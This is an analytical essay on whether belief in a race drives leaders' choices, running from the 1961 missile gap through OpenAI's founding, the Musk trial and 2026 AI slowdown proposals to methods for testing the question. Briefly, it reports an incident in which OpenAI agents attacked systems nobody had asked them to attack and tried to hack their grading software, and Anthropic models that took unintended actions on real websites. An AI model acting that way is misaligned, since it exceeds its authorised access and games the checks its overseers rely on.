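In February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new defence secretary, told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the White House promptly disowned the remark. In March Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for double the capacity to build Minuteman, the newest American ICBM. By September, American intelligence had used satellite photographs to lower its estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. A month later McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead.

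Kennedy's government had reasons to make this public, although a government that wanted only a bigger missile budget would have kept quiet. It was in a confrontation with Khrushchev over Berlin and wanted him to know that his bluff had failed. Kennedy would also have taken the blame for a missile gap in 1962, as Eisenhower had in 1960.

Bird and Bird write that the new estimate gave the government a basis for rationalising its weapons programmes in 1962 and 1963. The government did settle on fewer missiles than the Air Force wanted, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minutemen. According to the journalist David Halberstam, White House aides argued that 450 would do as much good as the 950 that McNamara was then requesting. McNamara agreed, but told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". If Halberstam's account is right, fear of a Soviet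 lead no longer drove the decision, but the senators and generals it had alarmed still influenced it through their votes and budgets.

There was also a respectable strategic case for continuing after September 1961. The Soviet Union could have started building missiles in large numbers at any time, and about five years later it did. The decision to continue is therefore weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks.

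Ellsberg, like Rotblat, changed his mind when the evidence changed, and neither man had much to gain from continuing to believe in the race. Ellsberg had worked seventy-hour weeks at RAND and had not joined its generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect. The new estimate, he wrote, "virtually demolished" the premise that the Soviets were seeking world conquest as Hitler had, since they had passed up their only chance to build a force that could disarm America. He then helped shape Gilpatric's speech. Both men told their stories decades later, after becoming prominent opponents of nuclear weapons, and may have remembered their turning points as sharper than they were.

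Belfield concludes that the experts who pressed for the missile build-up were mistaken, and that they brought it forward by perhaps five years. One reply is that nobody knew in 1958 that they were mistaken. A government may be right to guard against a 20 percent chance of disaster, even though the disaster usually would not have happened anyway. Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals. Belfield notes that the Americans estimated the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years.

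Belfield also lists the supposed "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s and the Soviet germ-weapons programme of the 1970s, which went ahead partly because Moscow wrongly assumed that the Americans were cheating on a treaty. His list does not show how common mistaken races are, because he went looking for them. Uncertainty justifies hedging while the evidence is poor and spending a good deal to improve it, but it does not excuse everything. Kennedy, for example, asked for more missiles in March 1961, when better photographs were only months away.

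### OpenAI's founders and Google

The documents from OpenAI's early years, unlike those from the missile gap, show that the founders talked more about a race in private than in public.

When OpenAI's founders announced the company in December 2015, they described a non-profit laboratory that would benefit humanity, and did not mention beating anyone. They were much blunter in their emails, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's replies. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop advanced AI whatever anyone did, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016 Musk told his co-founders that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and urged them to offer higher salaries because otherwise DeepMind would beat them. Musk was paying for those salaries,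 and the race was the reason he gave at the time for raising them.

In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google, and that without dramatic action everyone but Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". This is almost word for word the fear of losing relevance, and Musk had perhaps the least reason of anyone to worry about money.

These private messages suggest that race talk was not only a tool for impressing the public, but their writers were also trying to persuade their readers. In 2015 Altman was proposing an expensive project to a billionaire who was known to worry about Google, so the race argument was likely to appeal to him. In early 2018 Musk was arguing that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla, his car company, and a hopeless forecast helped his case. The emails are therefore better evidence that the founders expected the argument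 to work on each other than that they were frightened. Musk's money is better evidence of fear. He gave about $38 million to a non-profit that could not pay him a return, though Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) adds that he had first pledged $1 billion.

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose by turning it into a business. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports his testimony that he had meant OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google, which then had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" in AI. Fortune (2026) likewise traces OpenAI's founding to weeks of conversation between Musk and Altman about AI falling into the hands of profit-seeking giants,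 particularly Google. The two men agreed on hardly anything else in court, which makes their agreement on this point more credible.

Brockman testified that when Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, Musk told the staff he would build AI at Tesla and would not let safety hold him back. According to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*, Brockman recalled him saying there was no purpose in safety if "the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not". The reasoning resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team's precautions matter only if that team wins. If Brockman's account is accurate, Musk told the staff, with no voters or regulators in the room, that being behind was a reason to drop safety and catch up.

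If Musk did say it, this is some of the clearest evidence that belief in a race can change a leader's attitude to risk. But Brockman was a defendant with a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, recalling a conversation from eight years earlier. He also had a reason to make Musk look reckless, because Musk was presenting himself to the jury as a champion of AI safety. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) contrasts that portrait with OpenAI's claim that Musk was happy with a for-profit company so long as he could control it.

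### What a trial leaves out

Lawyers search thousands of messages for the few that help their client. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his diary that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk. Musk's lawyers used the diary to portray Brockman to the jury as a calculating opportunist, and the next day OpenAI's lawyer took him through the entries again so that he could explain them differently. Neither side had any use for entries that only showed what Brockman thought of Google.

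The judge narrowed the evidence further by telling the lawyers that this was not a trial about the safety risks of AI, so they had little reason to establish who had feared which rival, or when. Both sides also spent much of their time attacking each other's honesty. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Its verdict concerned his legal claims and does not settle whether Brockman remembered the sheep and wolves correctly.

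Much of the testimony was about control. Altman told the jury that Musk demanded complete control of a proposed for-profit company in 2017 and said he might pass it on to his children. Musk said he wanted control only at first, but according to Altman he would not sign a contract saying so. Such a demand could have come from real fear of Google, since Musk might have trusted nobody else to run an AI company, but he might also have used the threat from Google to gain control. In September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to Musk that he feared an AI dictatorship under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, but was proposing a structure that would let Musk himself become a dictator.

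OpenAI's later conduct allows a rough version of the second test. After it released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people thought it had overtaken Google, the rival its founders had feared. OpenAI did not slow down, and Brockman testified that it now spends $50 billion a year on computing, compared with $30 million in 2017. Musk founded a rival AI company, xAI, in 2023, and the judge remarked outside the jury's hearing that he was doing this "despite these risks". As at Los Alamos, the work continued after the situation that had prompted it had passed. But Google stayed close behind, whereas Germany had dropped out, and in most models of races a leader with a narrow lead has reason to speed up.

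### What officials heard and said about China

Altman had talked to his co-founders about Google, but he reportedly talked to the American government about China. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. According to the summary of their article in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, and one official called the claim a "sales pitch".

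Altman may have believed his claim, since a worried reader of China's 2017 AI plan could have imagined a secret programme behind it. Futurism, also drawing on The New Yorker, writes that he made the claim repeatedly from 2017 on. He could have repeated it sincerely, but a specific claim about a secret state project needs a source, and the officials who looked for one found nothing. The claim is the closest match to threat inflation in the AI record, because Altman wanted money and went well beyond any evidence that has emerged.

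The same reporting describes a plan inside OpenAI to raise money from several governments by making each afraid of being left out. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, called it "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", which "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". In this case, people privately discussed creating a perceived race to bring in money. OpenAI dropped the idea months later, after some employees threatened to quit. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* also relays a milder account, in which the discussions were about frameworks to encourage cooperation between nations. The New Yorker says that it reviewed documents from the time, and that the plan was real and popular with executives.

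None of this contradicts the emails about Google. OpenAI's leaders could fear Google while promoting the threat from China, and anyone in Washington who heard only about China would have learned little about what worried those leaders.

Biden administration officials look more consistent in what they said privately, said publicly and did. In private remarks that Axios described in January 2025, they talked about shaping every move to keep China from getting ahead. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Three weeks after the speech, the administration introduced its chip controls. The private remarks are the weakest evidence, because the officials were about to leave office and had a legacy to defend.

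Those officials left office without any news that China was not racing, so it is unknown whether such news would have led them to relax the controls. The argument in The Wire China that Beijing had no AGI programme appeared eight months later. It relied on public documents and the views of policy advisers, so an official with Groves's standard of proof would not have accepted it as final.

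## What AI companies and governments did in 2026 when slowing down was proposed

In 2026 the heads of several American AI companies said publicly that the whole industry should slow down. They then had to decide how fast to run their own companies. This was similar to a decision Biden's officials never had to make, about what to do if the race turned out to be unnecessary.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

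In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. But Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had reserved the right to relax key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

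Anthropic had pledged to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. It dropped that pledge in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, and attributed the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

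Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" by itself. For example, if an AI model could help expert teams make new kinds of biological weapons, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones, identify the worst threats and advise policymakers.

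Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix with promises that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic aims to keep to the stricter list whenever it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. A hunter in the Stag Hunt would make the same kind of promise. Anthropic's version commits it to fairly little, because the company judges for itself whether it is confident.

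One executive described the reasoning more bluntly. Semafor relays a remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it put more weight on other problems. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it might need later were beyond any single company's ability, and it cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible".

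An impossible safeguard would still be impossible without rivals, but a company with no rivals could have kept its promise and paused until the safeguard existed, losing only time and revenue. Anthropic's pledge might soon have forced a pause because the safeguard was technically difficult, and the company no longer wanted to be bound by the pledge because pausing would have meant losing income and falling behind competitors. The company's documents do not show how much each of these two losses mattered.

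OpenAI had reserved a similar option in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

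OpenAI's clause allows it to relax its rules only after a rival releases something dangerous. Anthropic revised its rules in February because of what it expected rivals to do, before any event that could have confirmed that expectation. Its revision is therefore closer to a decision based on belief in a race.

### Amodei's essay

Seven months later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive asked everyone to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, he was alarmed by the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, named partly after a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading them. Amodei thought that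 within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet.

He had said in January that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined. In the essay he wrote that he had not wanted one in 2023, when an open letter called for it, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought a delay of even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

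His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step on its own.

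A company that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy and faces some embarrassment, but it need not slow down much. Amodei made the step that would slow development depend on the other companies. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", so he was not offering to give up either.

Within hours Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Musk's reply seems to warrant some caution, because he signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and announced xAI less than four months later.

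### The response in Washington

Trump answered the next day that whoever wins AI wins. *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reports that he also suggested winning would itself help deal with the risks. If he meant this, he had little reason to see a conflict between speed and safety.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the same day that AI needed "some guardrails" but that the United States must not lose its edge over China. By 15 September he had hardened his position. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which he said a moratorium would give China that edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the companies held accountable for what they built, but he too stressed staying ahead of China.

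Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, called for "decisive action" to slow the pace of development. He knew about the same Chinese companies as Johnson but reached the opposite conclusion. Neither man offered a concrete proposal. Party explains their disagreement better than anything either had learned about China. The week before Jeffries's call, Barack Obama had urged Democrats to campaign on AI safety, and the midterm elections were less than two months away.

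David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, wrote that if the executives did not want superintelligence, the simplest course was to agree among themselves not to build it. Within a week, chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business). The Associated Press reported that the suit, filed on 18 September, alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

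Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The suit makes the companies' later conduct harder to interpret. If they fail to slow down together, they may fear a rival, or their lawyers may have warned them not to try. But antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself, so the suit wouldn't explain a refusal to do so.

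Trump's tone changed during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

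His condition about China barely changed, while his view of the dangers seemed to soften. News about AI systems breaking into other people's computers, or an election in which voters were worried about AI, could explain this even if he hadn't changed his mind about the race.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That day he also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which explains the accord's name. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

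The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems their developers never meant them to enter.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
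3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They took on no new legal duties, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quotes the companies' statement that they are "committed to doing this" and that turning the measures into law "may make sense" over time. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties or limit on speed and does not require companies to publish the audit results.

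Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight extends. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The accord is a weaker version of the first step in Amodei's plan, with outside auditors but no promise to give them the same access as an employee. It includes nothing from the second step that would slow anyone down.

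Gan, an economist, used a model of three competing companies to estimate what such an accord could achieve. The companies start by putting half of their computing power into making models more capable and 5 percent into safety, which gives a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If audits led each company to put 25 percent into safety, the risk would fall only to about 54 percent, because the companies would also put more into capability. A rule that forced all three to go very slowly would cut the risk to about 6 percent.

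These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and set the strength of competition so that companies would spend half of their computing on capability. Because the model assumes a race, it cannot show that rivalry makes real companies hurry. When he lowered the initial risk to 25 percent, the contest for first place explained less than half of the extra danger on average, and the rest came from each company ignoring the harm it might do to the others.

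In Gan's model, if one company slows almost to a halt, the other two slow down somewhat as well, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. Anthropic, by contrast, had justified dropping its pledge by arguing that pausing alone could make the world *less* safe. The two disagree because the companies in Gan's model are all equally careful, whereas Anthropic assumes that it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Anthropic may be right, but it has an interest in believing this, and outsiders can't easily check.

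### What the companies did next

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a new flagship model, shortly before it endorsed the slowdown. On the day of the accord, it introduced products meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon first in October, and by November it was assessing GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to OpenAI's model. Also in November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was reviewing Claude Mythos 5.2, a new version of Anthropic's most capable model.

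These releases are weaker evidence than they look. Companies plan and train models months before releasing them, and Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan. If a company spent two extra months testing a model and released it in December instead of October, outsiders would see only the December release. To detect the delay, they would need to know the original schedule, which companies rarely publish.

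Spending is also hard to interpret. According to Global Times, Anthropic had recently agreed to buy computing worth $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and more than $100 billion over ten years from Amazon. It was also paying about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX. Musk, who runs SpaceX and had endorsed Amodei's essay, was therefore earning a great deal from Anthropic's growth. A company can buy more computers and still slow its research if it uses them to serve customers or test safety, so the deals don't prove that Anthropic did not mean what it said, although the newspaper treats them as proof. Most of the large companies kept or raised their spending plans in October, before the worst of the fall in AI shares, but that isn't conclusive either.

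As of early December, there was no public confirmation that any signatory had slowed its work on making models more capable. According to Global Times, The Wall Street Journal noted in September that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its development. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October that its internal measure of capability had been rising at a steady rate, so the company had apparently neither sped up nor slowed down.

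The companies did take some precautions. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal tests. Anthropic did this without waiting for a competitor to do the same, even though the suspension made testing less realistic. OpenAI let two outside researchers, from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. They found several, and OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. But METR's report describes the system as it stood in July, so the September essay probably did not prompt this work.

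Moonshot, a Chinese company, is the clearest example of a developer giving up a measurable amount of capability. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored only 33 percent, so the new one was still much better at hacking, but Moonshot accepted the lower score while it was behind in the race.

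Altman also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public, saying it should wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may have done OpenAI little harm, because it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, according to Basu. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press.

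### Rival readings of the record

Someone who thinks the companies are in a race would have predicted much of this. Their leaders called for everyone to slow down, made only commitments that required little of them when acting on their own, and kept developing AI. Sacks took their failure to stop unilaterally as a sign of insincerity, but a frightened executive who believed other companies would overtake his would act the same way as one who cared only about revenue and wanted to sound responsible.

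Chinese analysts were less charitable about the companies' motives. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-lived technical lead into lasting barriers against newcomers. Sacks also called the proposal to slow down "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to protect itself.

Zhang suggested that talk of restraint could make slowing revenue growth look like "responsible leadership", and there is some evidence for this. Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans for a huge share sale, and Fortune reported in November that the company's revenue had risen by about 47 percent in the third quarter, after about 144 percent in the second. But 47 percent in three months is still fast growth, which few companies would need to excuse. Anthropic also told investors in its leaked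 prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The rules Anthropic asked for are better evidence of its motives than the timing is. A company trying to keep out newcomers can be expected to want small developers to face the same costs as large ones. But in its February policy, Anthropic wrote that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and Amodei addressed his September plan to frontier companies. Liu Dian, of Fudan University, argues that testing and audits would still hurt later entrants more than established leaders. That could be true of a company just reaching the frontier, which would face the full cost with less money.

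Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, made the other argument. He told Qi that improving Chinese models had made American companies nervous, and that a leader whose advantage is getting harder to keep will "want everyone else to slow down". Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group, and China would benefit if Washington relaxed its controls on chips, so the paper's choice of experts is hardly neutral.

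Yet Amodei openly says much of what Ma accuses him of. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", supported continued chip controls, and wanted to bring China under similar limits. In a paper on the prospects for 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". Ma therefore agrees that leaders believe in a race, but disapproves of that belief. Zhang offers an alternative explanation, because a company could want barriers against newcomers even if China had no AI industry.

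Others credit the safety failures of the summer, and the reversal between February and September is good evidence for their view. In February Anthropic loosened its own commitments because rivals might not slow down, but in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted everyone to slow down. Chinese rivals had not become less threatening in the meantime. Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis that Chinese models released over the summer came close to the American frontier. The profit motive remained too. But the evidence of danger had clearly changed, and Amodei named the incident that alarmed him.

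The incidents also explain details that the other accounts leave out. The accord's signatories probably promised to stop their models from hacking into other people's systems because at least one model had recently done so. Anthropic cut its tests off from the internet after its own models misbehaved, although no competitor had given it a reason to.

Belief in a race and alarm about the incidents can both influence the same leader. On the rational view, a leader who comes to see more danger has more reason to want restraint, but may still refuse to slow down first. This would explain both the timing and the conditions of Amodei's proposal. Ma could reply that a shrinking lead also explains both, since a company that can't get further ahead has reason to propose that everyone slow down.

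A binding limit that let a rival catch up would test those two accounts, because an executive who mainly feared an accident should accept it, while one who wanted to keep a lead should refuse it. Trump and Johnson opposed binding limits, arguing that China would benefit, and the accord contained none, so no executive had to choose between safety and rank in 2026.

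## How the effect could be tested

No executive had to choose between safety and rank in 2026, and researchers can't count on such a choice arising later. They can instead work out in advance what each explanation predicts, then look for or create situations in which the predictions differ. In the table, "hurrying" means spending more, loosening rules or releasing products sooner.

| Observation | Rational response to a rival | Fear of losing relevance | Political interests | Business incentives |
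|---|---|---|---|---|
| When leaders make race claims | After news about the rival | After news that lowers their own rank, even if a friend overtook them | Before votes, budget decisions and elections | Before financial results and share sales |
| What they say in private | Much the same as in public | More about rank | More about votes and budgets | More about customers and returns |
| What they do with no votes, budget or money to gain | Hurry if they fear the rival | Hurry if their rank is at risk | Stop hurrying | Stop hurrying |
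| What they do on learning that the rival is far behind | Slow down, unless speed pays anyway | Slow down, unless somebody else could overtake them | Keep making the claim while it works, or name another rival | Carry on while demand lasts |
| What they do when capital costs more | Protect spending where the contest is close | Keep spending after it stops paying | Ask for public money and cite the rival | Cut whatever no longer earns its cost |

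These predictions have exceptions. A leader in Game A, the invented contest in which moving fast is the better choice whatever the rival does, will not slow down on hearing that the rival is slow. A retired official has no budget to defend but may still have a stake in the race, such as a seat on a company's board. News about a friendly country may distinguish a rational response from fear of losing relevance better than news about an enemy would. If Canada overtook France in AI, a French minister who worried about security would have little reason to hurry, but one who worried about rank would have a strong one.

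### Giving leaders information at random

The most direct design is to tell a random half of a group of leaders something true about a rival, then compare what the two halves do. Because chance decides who hears the news, the halves should have similar donors, voters and temperaments. The experiments on Italian and European firms used this design.

An experiment on managers can help in choosing the message. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) recruited about 2,000 people in the United States and Britain who supervised at least one employee. Each watched one of three two-minute videos, which presented evidence that AI raises productivity, evidence that it displaces workers, or neutral facts about AI companies. Compared with the neutral video, the one about displaced workers lowered managers' intention to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to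 0.5 standard deviations, which means about two-thirds of those who watched it scored below the neutral group's average.

The productivity video had no detectable effect on average, probably because more than 70 percent of the managers already felt positive about AI. News that China is racing might affect members of Congress just as little, since they hear it constantly. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that Representative Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, worried at a January 2026 hearing that talk of winning the race had become "commonplace". Researchers therefore need to ask leaders what they believe first, and then give them information that differs from those beliefs.

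The neutral message must also be chosen carefully. In a pilot, Merritt and colleagues showed the comparison group a history of AI, but they replaced it because it might have changed managers' views on productivity. A neutral video about China could cause a similar problem by reminding viewers of the race.

Managers in this experiment only stated their intentions. Cullen (2025), in *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, registered a plan to ask the Italian firms, about a year later, what they had actually adopted, and to check employment records. She and her colleagues had already analysed the first answers before registering it, so the plan guards against selective reporting only in the later results. Baumann (2025), in *Innovation Across Borders*, registered the plan for the European survey three weeks before the survey began. It included a comparison of firms with good and poor access to credit,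 which could help to show whether a firm that ignores news about its competitors doesn't care about them or cares but can't borrow.

The main flaw of the design is that the people who agree to take part rarely make the decisions that matter. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. Most thought their governments were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

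That survey included an experiment in which a random selection of the officials read that some children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100. All the officials then judged whether AI would be good or bad for the country until that year. The answers of those who read the prompt differed by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Judging by the margin of error, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.22 points or more, even with roughly a thousand officials.

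Ordinary people are much easier to recruit than leaders, and they may be better substitutes than one would expect. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that researchers had run on both elites and the public. Effects differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) found that this result survived many checks. But elite samples are usually small, so a study can easily miss a real difference.

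Asking members of the public to imagine themselves as leaders is probably a mistake. *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations* (Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund, 2021) describes a study by Renshon and Kertzer in which hawks became more hawkish and doves more dovish when asked to do this. The exercise exaggerated their own views without making them think like leaders. Researchers can use the public to test whether a message is clear and surprising, but they need officials to find out how officials respond to it.

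### How many leaders a study needs

Suppose half of the members of the House of Representatives would support a faster AI programme without any news, and 60 percent would support it after hearing that China is ahead. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, which means that the study would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. With the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group is

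7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares supporting the programme in the two groups. Here that gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 people per group and 770 altogether.

The House has only 435 members. If all of them took part, the study could reliably detect a change of about 13 percentage points, but not one of 10. If 20 percent took part, each group would have about 43 members, and the change would have to be almost 30 points to be reliably detected.

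A study that small would also exaggerate any effect it detected. With 43 people per group, a difference has to be about 21 points to count as significant. If the true effect were 10 points, every significant result in the right direction would be at least twice the true effect.

Even a 20 percent response rate may be optimistic. In NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur describes classifying 256 members of Congress as critical, positive or mixed about AI and asking members whether they agreed. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements, which together make up 19 percent of the members she had classified, or 9 percent of Congress. Anxious communications staff also asked her for softer labels, and a dozen Democrats were moved out of the "critical" category. An academic survey that goes through the same offices could easily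 end up measuring what press staff think is safe to say.

State legislators are more promising subjects. There are more than 7,000 of them, and *The State of Surveying Legislators* (Maestas, Neeley and Richardson 2021) describes them as accessible in ways that members of Congress are not. But response rates vary a lot. In the summer of 2024, Understory sent a survey to 7,383 state legislators and received 207 responses, less than 3 percent. The plan for *A National Survey of State Legislators' Views on Health Infrastructure* assumes that 15 percent will answer. A study with two groups could detect a difference of about 8 percentage points between them at a 15 percent response rate, but only a difference of about 19 points or more at Understory's rate.

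Legislators who take part may still ignore the information. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) found in a field experiment that most state legislators did not care about learning what the public thought. If only half of the legislators in a study read the message, an effect of 10 points among readers shrinks to 5 points in the whole group. The study then needs about 1,560 people per group, four times as many as if everyone read the message.

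Researchers can recover some of this precision by questioning the same people before and after the message. If earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required sample roughly in half. Researchers can also spend more time collecting responses. Dietrich and colleagues recount that Heidi Hardt met 120 NATO officials one at a time over six months and gave each a five-minute experiment on paper. That is a large sample for such senior people, but with 60 in each group, only a change of about 24 points or more would show up reliably.

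### Comparing leaders who heard more with leaders who heard less

When researchers can't hand out information, they can look for news that reached some leaders more than others. Suppose that 40 percent of the members of an intelligence committee and 35 percent of other legislators support a larger AI budget. The committee then hears a secret briefing about a rival, and support rises to 55 percent on the committee and 42 percent elsewhere. Support grew by 15 points on the committee and 7 points elsewhere, so the estimated effect of the briefing is 8 points, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

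Wheaton's study of Soviet growth compared one year with another, so it treated every member of Congress as equally exposed to the CIA's figures. Those figures appeared each year in the publications of the Joint Economic Committee, whose members presumably paid more attention to them than most of Congress did. A better test, which Wheaton's material might support, would check whether those members' votes changed more than their colleagues' votes after a surprising figure.

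Leaders are not exposed to such news by chance, which weakens this comparison. Legislators seek seats on committees whose subjects they already care about, and a committee that hears about a foreign rival also hears from contractors. Members also talk to each other, so the news soon reaches the comparison group and makes the estimated effect too small. The CIA's figures, for example, circulated widely in Washington.

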